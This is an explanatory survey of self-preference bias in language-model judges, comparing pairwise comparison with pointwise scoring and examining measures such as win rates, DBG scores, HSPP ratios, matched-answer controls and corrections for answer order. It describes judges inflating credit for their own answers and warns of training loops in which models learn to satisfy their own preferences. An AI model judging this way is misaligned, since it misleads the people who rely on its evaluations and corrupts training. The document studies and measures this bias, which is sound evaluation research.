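# Self-preference in language-model judges: pairwise comparison versus pointwise scoring

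## How language models judge answers, and what self-preference is

An LLM judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to evaluate answers from models or people. Self-preference is the judge's tendency to rate its own answers more favourably than their quality warrants. Researchers mainly look for it using pairwise comparison, in which the judge chooses between its own answer and a rival's, or pointwise scoring, in which it scores one answer at a time. The same judge can choose one answer in a comparison but give the other a higher score.

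### What LLM judges are for

A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but not whether a travel article is engaging. Human raters can judge that, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested strong language models as a substitute for them. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases, about as often as the human raters agreed with one another.

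Public leaderboards now use judges to rank models. AlpacaEval, for instance, ranks chat models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. In the snapshot that *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used for comparison, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was only 1.09 percentage points. Judges also score benchmarks such as HealthBench, which tests medical chat assistants on 5,000 cases using 48,562 yes-or-no criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference shifted models' HealthBench scores by up to 10 points.

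Judges' verdicts are also used in training. A developer can have a judge score thousands of candidate examples and train a new model on the highest-scoring ones. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) studied this procedure. The verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn higher rewards. A biased judge then affects what models learn as well as how their quality is reported. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models come to satisfy their own preferences without getting better at the task.

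### The same two answers, judged both ways

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter. Model J explains in four sentences that the starch in the crumb recrystallises as it cools, and that this happens fastest a little above freezing. Model R, from another developer, gives the same cause in two sentences and adds that freezing the loaf avoids the problem. J then judges both answers.

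In pairwise comparison, J receives the question and both answers, one of them its own, in a single prompt. The answers are labeled A and B, without the models' names. J says which is better or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues' prompt instructs the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to explain its reasoning briefly before giving a verdict.

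In pointwise scoring, J receives the question with a single answer and rates that answer from 1 to 10. It rates the other answer in a separate prompt that includes nothing from the first. Suppose J gives both its own answer and R's an 8. J has then preferred its own answer in the pairwise comparison but tied the two in pointwise scoring. It may have had a slight preference that a ten-point scale was too coarse to register, or it may have had no preference until it saw the two answers side by side.

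Pointwise scoring has several other names, including direct assessment, absolute scoring, single answer grading and individual measurement. It requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison when there are many models to evaluate. For each prompt, eight models yield eight answers to score but 28 pairs to compare, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But Zheng and colleagues thought single scores might not reflect subtle differences between answers, and might change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

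Some of the evidence on self-preference comes from variants of these formats. Rubric scoring is a form of pointwise scoring in which the judge says whether an answer meets each of a list of criteria. Some criteria are mechanical, such as "the answer contains no commas", while others are debatable, such as whether a medical reply has the right tone. The score is the share of criteria the answer meets, sometimes weighted. In listwise ranking, the judge orders several answers from best to worst. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used this format on 620 questions from practising physicians. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all the answers, including its own, with the names hidden and the order random.

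Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring differ in whether the prompt includes a competing answer and whether the judge gives a choice or a number. These two features can vary separately. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested a hybrid in which the judge reads both answers together but scores each one. Ansari and colleagues also asked for scores from 0 to 5 on five criteria alongside each ranking. These are not pointwise scores in the strict sense, because the judges scored every answer with seven others in view.

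### What counts as self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) describes self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs above those of others when human annotators consider them equally good. "Self" here means that the same underlying model wrote the text and judged it, and does not imply that the model has any notion of itself.

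An older name for the effect is self-enhancement bias, a term Zheng and colleagues borrowed from social psychology in 2023. They found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, there was little data, and Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the bias was real. Much of the later work has tried to rule out two other explanations for such results.

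One possible reason a judge prefers its own answer is that the answer really is better. If J wrote the clearer explanation of stale bread, it should win, and a strong model that usually picks its own answers may be judging correctly. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers. The full panel of eight judges also put Opus first by a wide margin, so most of that figure probably reflects good answers. Even so, Opus placed its answers about one position higher than the other seven judges did. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers came last in the panel's rankings, placed them above only 18.8% of competitors, but that was still about a third of a position higher than the other judges placed them. Physicians had not finished checking the answers when Ansari and colleagues published, so "better" here means rated better by other models.

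Leniency can also explain a judge's high scores for itself. A judge that gives its own answer an 8 where a human gives it a 6 may give every model two points too many. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), one of the five judges, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher average scores than the other four on every dimension of the rubric. Researchers can mistake quality for bias if they compare a judge's scores for itself with its scores for other models, or leniency for bias if they compare them with a human's scores. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies tended to guard against one of these errors but make the other. A sound measure has to allow for both quality and leniency, for instance by measuring how much extra credit the judge gives itself over equally good answers from other models.

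Correcting for quality and strictness can greatly change the measured self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each selected story elements from a shared pool and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher on average than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Across the eight judges that made real use of the scale, the average advantage for a judge's own work fell to 0.003 points after the correction. However, the task removed the models' own wording, which may be much of what a judge favours in ordinary answers.

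Family preference is the same tendency directed at answers by models from the judge's own developer or model line. Awuni and colleagues measured it apart from self-preference by never letting a judge evaluate its own text. In all four families of open-weight models they tested, the family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other judges, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Family preference complicates the choice of a comparison group, because comparing how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats its family's answers will understate self-preference if the judge favours both.

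Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own news summaries from those by two other models and human writers with 73.5% accuracy. Self-recognition differs from self-preference because a model can favour its own text without identifying it. For example, J might like four-sentence explanations and also tend to write them.

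### Position bias and score calibration

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and called whichever came first more detailed. Its verdict flipped when the answers were swapped, which is called a reversal. Awuni and colleagues found reversals in 55.4% of pairs among the open-weight judges they tested. The direction of the bias varies between judges. On identical material, Gondara and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B leaned towards the second answer and a Nemotron model towards the first. Order matters less when one answer is plainly stronger. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two models from different performance tiers, and the same model won all ten reruns in either order. If a judge leans towards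 the first answer, position bias will look like self-preference when its own answer comes first and may hide self-preference when its own answer comes second. Pointwise scoring avoids this problem because the prompt contains only one answer.

Score calibration is how a judge's scores map onto quality: how strict the judge is, which part of the scale it uses and how finely it divides that part. Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) had twelve models grade Brazilian students' essays from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points on the same essays, although all twelve correlated about equally well with human graders. None of that spread is self-preference, because students wrote the essays. Judges also use fewer scores than a scale offers. When Gondara and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 100, between 74.7% and 99.6% of each judge's scores were multiples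 of five, and the scale was equivalent to one with only 7 to 12 equally used levels. When a judge scores its own answers, strictness can therefore be mistaken for bias against itself and generosity for self-preference. A coarse judge can also give two answers the same score, which hides any preference between them. Pairwise comparison largely avoids these problems because the judge applies the same standard to both answers.

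### What a change of format might change

A judge's scores and rankings can suggest opposite biases, as they did for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the eight judges in the medical study. On the scale from 0 to 5, Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges gave them. In its rankings from the same evaluations, it placed those answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did. A judge that marks every answer down, but its rivals' answers more than its own, would produce this pattern. Terra would seem harsh on itself from the scores alone, even though its rankings would make it one of the most biased of the eight judges. Terra had all eight answers in front of it both times, so the difference comes from the form of the verdict and not from the presence of rivals.

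The format might also change the bias itself. When a judge can compare its own answer with a rival's, it may find its own easier to pick out and favour. Pombal and colleagues suggest this as a reason why they found much more self-preference in pairwise comparison than in formats that take one answer at a time. But a choice could also reveal a slight existing preference that scores had rounded away, and both explanations could be true. If the format changes the bias itself, moving from choices to scores would remove some of it, but if the format changes only how well the bias shows, a judge that looks fair in its scores may still be biased.

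## Choosing a measure that works for both choices and scores

To tell whether a format changes the bias or only how easily it can be detected, researchers need a measure of self-preference that works for both choices and scores. The measure has to exclude any preference explained by the quality of the answers. It also has to convert a choice between two answers and a gap between two scores into the same units, and the conversion method can make the same preference look weak or strong.

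### Why the raw win rate fails

The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, calculated this rate for eleven judges, each of which compared its own answers with those of the same seven models. The questions covered maths, general knowledge and programming, and had answers that a program could check. Judges that picked their own answers more often also tended to get more questions right, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three sets of questions. The rate at which judges pick their own answers therefore largely reflects how good those answers are.

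How often a judge picks its own answer can be a misleading measure of self-preference in either direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had pairs of models judge each other's answers to AlpacaEval prompts and compared the verdicts with those of three outside models. Llama-3.1-8B (8B is its size, eight billion parameters) picked its own answer over Qwen2.5-7B's 44.4% of the time, while the outside models picked Llama's answer only 33.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answer over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 52.3% of the time, and the outside models picked it 54.5% of the time. Compared with the outside models, Llama-3.1-8B favoured itself and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did not, even though only the Qwen model picked its own answer more than half the time.

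### Comparing the judge with a reference judgment

One remedy is to compare the judge's verdicts with a reference judgment. When a program can check the answers, Chen, Wei and colleagues keep only the pairs in which exactly one answer is right, and calculate two rates:

Legitimate self-preference ratio = right answers of its own that the judge picked ÷ all answers of its own that the judge picked

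Harmful self-preference propensity = wrong answers of its own that the judge picked ÷ all wrong answers of its own

For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the first rate was about 97% and the second was 86%. Both can be high because they have different denominators. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so it can vote for most of them and still be right nearly every time it picks itself. Suppose there are 200 questions that only one of models J and R answers correctly, and J is right on 180 of them. J picks its own answer on 170 of those 180 and on 17 of the 20 it got wrong. Then 170 of J's 187 votes for itself are right, or 91%, but J also voted for 85% of its own wrong answers.

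Most open-ended tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues propose the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG score = J's win rate when J judges − J's win rate when the gold judges do

The gold judges are three outside models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the examples above, the DBG score is 10.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B and −2.2 points for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. To check the gold judges, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare three pairs of models on their answers to 100 prompts. The people and the gold judges agreed on only 74% of the comparisons, but their win rates differed by at most 3 points because most of the disagreements cancelled out. This supports using the gold judges for overall win rates, but a DBG score of 2 or 3 points is too close to their error to mean much.

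The size of the DBG score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. Chen, Wang and colleagues derive it from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning differences in strength into chances of winning:

Chance that J picks its own answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(q + b))

Here q is how much better J's answer is than R's, and b is J's bias towards itself. Suppose b is 0.4. If the answers are equally good, the bias raises J's chance of picking its own answer from 50% to about 60%, a DBG score of 10 points. If J's answer would win 95% of the time without the bias, the same bias adds only about 1.5 points. A researcher who tested pairwise comparison on close pairs and pointwise scoring on lopsided ones could therefore find a difference between the formats that came only from the choice of pairs.

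### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge

Researchers can also compare how different judges evaluate the same answer. The answer's quality doesn't change between judges, so it cannot explain why J rates the answer higher than other judges do. Ansari and colleagues did this by comparing each medical judge's ranking of its own answers with the other seven judges' rankings of them.

A judge's measured self-preference depends on which other judges it is compared with. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared its own answers with gemma-2-9b-it's, it picked its own 61.0% of the time. When the Gemma model judged the same pairs, it picked Llama's answers only 34.0% of the time. The 27-point gap can't all be attributed to Llama, because Gemma was also judging its own work. The gold judges picked Llama's answers 48.6% of the time, so about 12 points of the gap are attributable to Llama and 15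 to Gemma.

Panickssery and colleagues used the same reasoning to look for self-preference without any reference judgment. If two models judge the same pairs and neither favours itself, their win rates for themselves should add up to 100%, since one model's win is the other's loss. Llama's 61.0% and Gemma's 66.0% add up to 127%. The excess is evidence that at least one of the models favours itself, but it doesn't show which. A total of 100% would not rule out bias, because one model might favour itself while the other underrates itself by the same amount.

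Even neutral outside judges may have different preferences from J, so a gap between J's verdicts and theirs does not by itself show that J recognised its own text.

### Testing the judge on another model's mistakes

A reference judgment can show that a judge made a mistake in its own favour, but not that it did so because the answer was its own. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and it would do the same for any other model's wrong answer. Guessing can also produce a high DBG score without any self-preference. If J's answers should win 10% of the time but J picks them half the time by guessing, its score is 40 points.

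Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this, which they call the evaluator quality baseline. They start with the questions on which J's answer was worse than R's. They then replace J's answer with one from another model that was also worse than R's, and have J judge again. Self-preference is the average difference between two probabilities:

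Chance that J votes for its own losing answer over R's − chance that J votes for another model's losing answer over R's

The judge, the question and R's answer stay the same, so a question that leads J to guess should affect both probabilities equally. If several other models also gave losing answers, Roytburg and colleagues average over those models. A paired t-test then compares the two probabilities question by question and checks whether the average difference is reliably above zero.

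They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. About half of the results remained statistically significant, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a bias against the judge's own answers. The effect nearly vanished on MATH500, but seven of the eleven judges still favoured their own answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong MMLU answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more than it voted for other models' wrong answers.

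Another prominent figure from the study, 89.6%, is harder to interpret. The body of the paper describes it as the average share of measured self-preference that the judges' uncertainty accounts for, while the lay summary on the conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes it as the share of reported cases with no sign of true self-preference. The results fit the first description. Excluding the two news-summary datasets, subtracting the control reduces how often judges vote for their own losing answers by 89.6% on average. However, the starting rates include votes that a guessing judge would cast anyway, so a large percentage reduction can leave a considerable bias. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the reduction was 63%, but the judge still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, based on only 20 wrong answers.

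The control can also change which judges look most biased. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a DBG score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and only 2.1 points for the 14B version, and recommended larger models as less biased judges. Roytburg and colleagues reran the test using the same answers. The 0.5B model picked its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, and other models' losing answers at almost the same rate. The 14B model picked its own losing answers only 24.9% of the time, but this was 9.2 percentage points higher than its rate for other models' losing answers. The smaller model's high DBG score therefore seems to reflect guesswork, and the evidence of self-preference is stronger for the larger model. The larger model may still be the better judge, since it picks fewer losing answers overall.

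The control's main weakness is that two losing answers may not be equally bad. GPT-4 was 22.8 points less likely to vote for its own losing summaries of XSUM news articles than for those of other models, which included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. These two are newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries. However, Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges and the models that replaced them had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85. On the maths, knowledge and programming tests, they also tried using only answers with the same mistake, or only models of similar accuracy. The results were broadly similar, although some estimates close to zero changed sign.

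### Which remedies suit which format

In pairwise comparison, researchers can check J's choice directly against a reference judgment that names a winner. For pointwise scores, they need either reference scores on the same scale or a rule for picking a winner from J's scores. Comparing several judges on the same answer works in both formats, but a strict judge gives every answer a lower score, so researchers have to correct for strictness before comparing scores.

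Roytburg and colleagues tested their control only in pairwise comparison, but a study could easily adapt it to pointwise scoring. J would score its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers to the same questions, and the average gap would estimate J's self-preference. J's general strictness would cancel out because J gives all the scores. The control is therefore a good candidate for a study of both formats, provided that the other models' wrong answers are about as bad as J's.

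### Turning scores into choices

Even after controlling for quality, pairwise comparison measures self-preference as a probability of winning, while pointwise scoring measures it as a gap in points. Suppose J's and R's answers are equally good, but J gives its own an average of 4.2 and R's 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. We can't readily tell from this 0.4-point gap how strongly J would prefer its own answers in a pairwise comparison.

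Panickssery and colleagues divide the judge's score for its own answer by the sum of the two scores. They first average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, so a score of 4.2 might mean an 80% chance of a 4 and a 20% chance of a 5. In the example:

4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 3.8) = 0.525

This looks almost like a tie because 0.5 means no preference, but on a scale from 1 to 5 the measure can only range from 1/6 to 5/6. A judge that always gave itself a 5 and its rival a 1 would reach only 0.83, while a judge that always picked itself in pairwise comparison would reach 1. The measure also depends on how strictly the judge scores. Scores of 2.2 and 1.8 have the same gap of 0.4 points but give 0.55. Comparing these figures with pairwise win rates can therefore make self-preference look weaker in pointwise scoring even if the underlying bias is the same.

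Another conversion treats each score as a fixed value plus random noise. Suppose the noise in the two scores is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between the scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The average gap of 0.4 is 0.57 standard deviations above zero, so J's own answer gets the higher score about 71% of the time. This is a clear preference, although the same scores gave 0.525 under the earlier conversion.

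The predicted win rate depends heavily on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 1, J's answer would win 61% of the time, and with 0.25 it would win 87%. Researchers can estimate the noise by having J score the same answers repeatedly. But many studies use settings that make a model give nearly the same output every time, and with so little noise, even a tiny gap predicts a near-certain win. The noise may also be correlated between the two scores. If J misunderstands a question and marks both answers down, the shared error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula is another option. It gives 60% if a point on J's scale equals one unit of quality in the formula, but there is no reason to assume that it does.

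The third conversion depends only on which score is higher. Pombal and colleagues count a win if the judge scores its own answer higher, a loss if it scores the rival's higher, and a tie if the scores are equal. The table applies the three conversions to several pairs of scores, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5.

| Own score and rival's score | Own score ÷ sum | Chance of winning with noise | Higher score wins |
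|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 and 3.8 | 0.525 | 71% | Win |
| 2.2 and 1.8 | 0.55 | 71% | Win |
| 4.0 and 3.9 | 0.506 | 56% | Win |
| 5.0 and 1.0 | 0.83 | Over 99% | Win |

Counting wins, ties and losses lets researchers compare the formats without estimating the noise, and the counts stay the same if a judge takes a point off every answer. But counting treats a gap of 0.1 points the same as a gap of 4, and it is sensitive to rounding. If J always gives the most likely whole number, it scores both answers 4 and they tie. If it instead draws a whole number at random according to its probabilities, J's answer can get a 4 or a 5 and R's a 3 or a 4, so J's answer wins 36% of the time and ties the other 64%. Researchers therefore have to decide how to treat ties before they can compare the formats.

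### The HSPP ratio, and why ratios and differences can disagree

Pombal and colleagues use wins, ties and losses to apply a single measure to pairwise comparison, pointwise scoring and rubric scoring. They look at the pairs in which an answer should lose according to the reference judgment, and count how often the judge gives that answer a tie or a win instead. This is the judge's rate of false credit. They then calculate:

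HSPP ratio = rate of false credit for the judge's own answers ÷ average rate of false credit for unrelated models' answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues introduced harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP). The ratio adds a comparison with other models, excluding the judge's own family so that family preference does not hide self-preference. A ratio of 1 means the judge is no more generous to itself than to unrelated models, and a ratio of 1.5 means it gives itself false credit 50% more often. A judge that is lenient or guesses will also give false credit to other models, so the ratio partly controls for both.

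Unlike Roytburg and colleagues' control, the ratio does not match answers question by question. A strong model may make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this with GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, calculating the ratio from individual tests that a program had failed but the judge marked as passed. GPT-5's ratio was 20. It was still between 5 and 12 when they compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only the tests that both models' programs had failed, so subtle mistakes probably do not explain all of GPT-5's self-preference.

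The rate of false credit depends heavily on whether ties count. When Pombal and colleagues had judges mark criteria one at a time on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, ties made up between 88% and 98% of the false credit that judges gave their own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues' measure would exclude those ties because it counts only cases in which the judge picks its own wrong answer. Suppose 100 of J's answers should lose, and J's scores produce 6 wins, 60 ties and 34 losses. J's rate of false credit is 66% if ties count and 6% if they do not. Pointwise scores often tie because judges use few of the available numbers, so a study that counts ties may find a high rate of false credit for every model under pointwise scoring.

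High rates of false credit for every model bring the HSPP ratio closer to 1. Suppose that in pairwise comparison, J gives false credit to 15% of its own answers and 10% of other models' answers. The ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 5 percentage points. In pointwise scoring, J gives false credit to 66% of its own answers and 60% of others', so the ratio is 1.1 and the difference is 6 points. Self-preference is then much stronger in pairwise comparison if measured by the ratio, but slightly stronger in pointwise scoring if measured by the difference.

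The ratio also has a ceiling, because a judge's false-credit rate for its own answers cannot exceed 100%. The ratio can reach 10 if the rate for other models is 10%, but only 1.67 if that rate is 60%. On IFEval, for example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly passed 95% of the criteria that its own answers failed and 88% of those that unrelated models' answers failed. Its ratio was 1.08, and the highest possible was 1.14.

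The choice between ratios and differences also changes which judges appear most biased. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick passed 78% of its own failed tests and 58% of other models', while GPT-oss-120B passed 20% of its own and 3% of other models'. GPT-oss-120B has the higher ratio (5.97 against 1.34), but Llama 4 Maverick has the larger difference (20 points against 17).

The odds ratio avoids the ceiling. The odds of false credit are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio divides the odds for the judge's own answers by the odds for other models' answers. In the invented example, it is 1.59 in pairwise comparison and 1.29 in pointwise scoring, so self-preference still looks stronger in pairwise comparison, but the gap is smaller than with the HSPP ratios. The odds ratio also fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the same bias multiplies the odds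 by the same amount however good the answers are.

A leaderboard operator may care most about the difference, because it is the share of verdicts on losing answers that self-preference changes, while someone who wants to know how unequally a judge treats its own answers may prefer a ratio. A study that compares formats should report false-credit rates for the judge's own answers and for other models' answers, and count ties separately, so that readers can check whether the result depends on the measure.

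## Measuring self-preference in pairwise comparison when answer order matters

Position bias can look like self-preference or hide it, depending on where the judge's own answer appears in the prompt. Researchers can separate the two by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Their estimate of self-preference then depends on how they combine the two verdicts, especially when the verdicts differ.

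### Showing each pair in both orders

J first compares its own answer, in position A, with R's answer, in position B. In a separate prompt, it compares the same answers with the positions swapped. The researcher then works out whether each verdict favors J or R, because a vote for A is a vote for J in the first prompt and for R in the second.

Researchers can record J's choice or the probability it gives to each option. Panickssery and colleagues recorded the probabilities and averaged them over the two orders. Probabilities can show a preference that is not visible in the choices. Suppose J picks the second answer in both orders, with 95% probability when that answer is its own and 80% when it is R's. J chooses each answer once, but its own answer has an average probability of 57.5%. But researchers often have only the choices. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*,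 tested judges from nine providers, most of which do not disclose these probabilities.

Using only one order can cause a large error. If J has no preference for its own answers but picks the first of two equally good answers 80% of the time, its answers will win 80% of comparisons when they always come first and 20% when they always come second. Putting each pair in a random order removes this error from the average over many pairs. But each pair then has only one verdict, so the researcher can't count reversals.

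### Combining the two verdicts

A logistic model shows what different ways of combining the verdicts do to the result. It has a self-pull s, which draws J towards its own answer, and a position-pull b, which draws J towards the first answer:

Chance that J picks its own answer when it comes first = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + b))

Chance that J picks its own answer when it comes second = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − b))

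Here b stands only for position bias, whereas in the Bradley–Terry formula above it stood for J's bias towards itself. It is negative if J leans towards the second answer. Suppose the two answers are equally good, so that s consists entirely of self-preference, and let s be 0.5. The table shows the results for four strengths of position bias, assuming that the two verdicts on a pair are independent random draws.

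| Position-pull b | Own answer picked when first | Own answer picked when second | Average of both orders | Pairs left after discarding reversals | Own answer's share of those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 53% | 73% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 42% | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 10% | 73% |

Averaging the two orders stops position bias from favouring either author, but it also makes self-preference look weaker. At b = 3, J picks its own answer only 52% of the time on average, although s has not changed. Without any self-pull, J would pick its own answer 95% of the time when it came first and 5% when it came second. Because position almost determines both verdicts, the self-pull can add only two or three percentage points to each rate. Counting a reversal as half a win gives the same 52%, because it also averages the two verdicts.

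Discarding reversals has the opposite problem. J's own answer wins 73% of the remaining pairs at any value of b, which overstates the 62% it would win without position bias. A pair remains only if J picks the same answer in both orders. The odds that J picks its own answer both times rather than R's both times are e^(2s), or 2.72 to 1, while the odds in a single unbiased comparison are e^s, or 1.65 to 1. Stronger position-pull also leaves fewer pairs, with only a tenth remaining at b = 3.

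A better method is to average the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that J picks its own answer divided by the chance that it picks R's. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show that the two orders are enough to separate position from preference. In the notation used here:

s = (log-odds when J's answer is first + log-odds when it is second) ÷ 2

b = (log-odds when J's answer is first − log-odds when it is second) ÷ 2

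At b = 3, the log-odds are 3.5 and −2.5, which gives s = 0.5 and b = 3. Converting s back into a probability gives the correct 62%.

This calculation works on a single pair if the judge's probabilities are available. If only its choices are available, researchers have to estimate those probabilities from many pairs, and the result is sensitive to small changes in the counts when position bias is strong. Suppose J picks its own answer in 97 of 100 pairs when that answer comes first and in 8 of 100 when it comes second. The estimate of s is 0.52, but it would be 0.25 if the first count were 95. Pooling pairs with very different gaps in quality also tends to pull the estimate towards zero, so a regression that accounts for those gaps is safer than a calculation from two overall percentages.

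### When the verdicts are not independent

Many studies set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. If this makes the verdicts deterministic, J always picks the answer with the stronger total pull. With s = 0.5 and b = 3 on every pair, every verdict reverses when the answers swap places, so averaging the two orders gives 50% and discarding reversed verdicts leaves no data. If s stays at 0.5 and b is below 0.5, J picks its own answer every time.

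In practice s varies between pairs, because sometimes J's answer is better and sometimes R's is. Suppose it varies just enough for a deterministic J to pick its own answer 97% of the time when first and 8% when second, as before. The average is still 52%. J's answer wins in both orders whenever it wins from second position, which happens in 8% of pairs, and R's answer wins in both orders in 3%. If we discard the pairs whose winner changes with the order, J's answer wins 72% of the rest. Without position bias, a deterministic judge's choice never changes with the order, so no pairs are discarded and J's answer wins the correct 62%. Discarding therefore overstates self-preference more as position bias grows. The pairs that remain are those in which J judged one answer much stronger.

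In practice, a judge's verdicts in the two answer orders can be nearly independent. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could choose a correct mathematical proof over an incorrect one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. On the pairs it got right with the correct proof first, it was also right after the swap 70.4% of the time, barely above the 69.7% for all pairs in that order.

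Awuni and colleagues show how much the combining rule can matter with real judges. Family preference in their panel was 6.7 percentage points when they counted reversals as half a win each, and 21.1 points when they kept only consistent pairs. Part of this gap arises because more than half of the pairs reversed, and counting those as half a win pulls the measured preference toward zero. But if every judge had reversed equally often, this would have reduced 21.1 points to about 9, not 6.7. The rest of the gap arises because Qwen reversed on 42.1% of pairs and Gemma on 78.8%, so discarding reversals gives Qwen's verdicts far more weight. Awuni and colleagues therefore treat the 21.1 points as a sensitivity check and not as a corrected estimate.

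### Estimating position and self-preference together

Researchers can also include position in a statistical model of all the verdicts. *DIAL* (2026) traces order effects in Bradley–Terry models to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, fitted such a model to the verdicts of fifteen judges. Each judge compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the answers were built from true and false statements. The model gave each answer a quality value and added one term for position and another for elaborate wording.

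Several recent judges had a clear position-pull. It was 0.95 for GPT-5.1 and 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, both towards the first answer, so they would pick the first of two equally good answers about 72% and 80% of the time, respectively. The Opus figure comes from a single set of 30 answers. Both models still identified the five best answers in every set they judged, because the researchers had collected judgments in both orders and the best answers were clearly better than the rest.

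A judge's position bias can also change with the task or the prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for three models that compared summaries, and Xu and colleagues tested the same three on factual answers. On the scale used here for b, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias in either study, and GPT-4o-mini favored the second answer in both, at −1.1 and −0.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of −4.7 on the summaries but only 0.05 on the factual answers. It picked the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs, and the first in both orders for only one. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and subtract it from the results of another.

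Xu and colleagues note that their model can include a self-preference term, but comparisons by a single judge J cannot separate self-preference from quality. If the model includes a bonus for J's own answers, raising the quality of all those answers by 0.5 and lowering the bonus by 0.5 leaves every predicted verdict the same, so no number of comparisons can show which version is right. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with their term for elaborate wording, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the split between that term and quality. The effect of position can be separated from quality because the same answer appears in both positions, whereas the self-preference bonus applies to J's answers in every comparison.

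Swapping the order therefore corrects only for position. To interpret s as self-preference, researchers still need a reference judgment, matched answers from other models or the verdicts of other judges. If several judges share the same quality values and only J's verdicts include the bonus, researchers can measure the bonus. None of these studies fitted self-preference and position in a single model. Awuni and colleagues came closest, but they averaged out position before estimating family preference.

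### Ties and false credit

A tie option lets a judge report that it sees no meaningful difference. Without one, a win rate can't show how often the judge had a preference. If J picks its own answer 62% of the time, it may have a preference in every pair, or it may prefer its own answer in 37% of pairs and R's in 13%, and guess in the other half. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish between such cases. But a tie option can also hide a slight self-preference that a forced choice would have revealed, and judges vary widely in how often they use it. In Awuni and colleagues' pilot, Falcon 40B declared a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts, compared with an average of 3.4% for the judges they kept.

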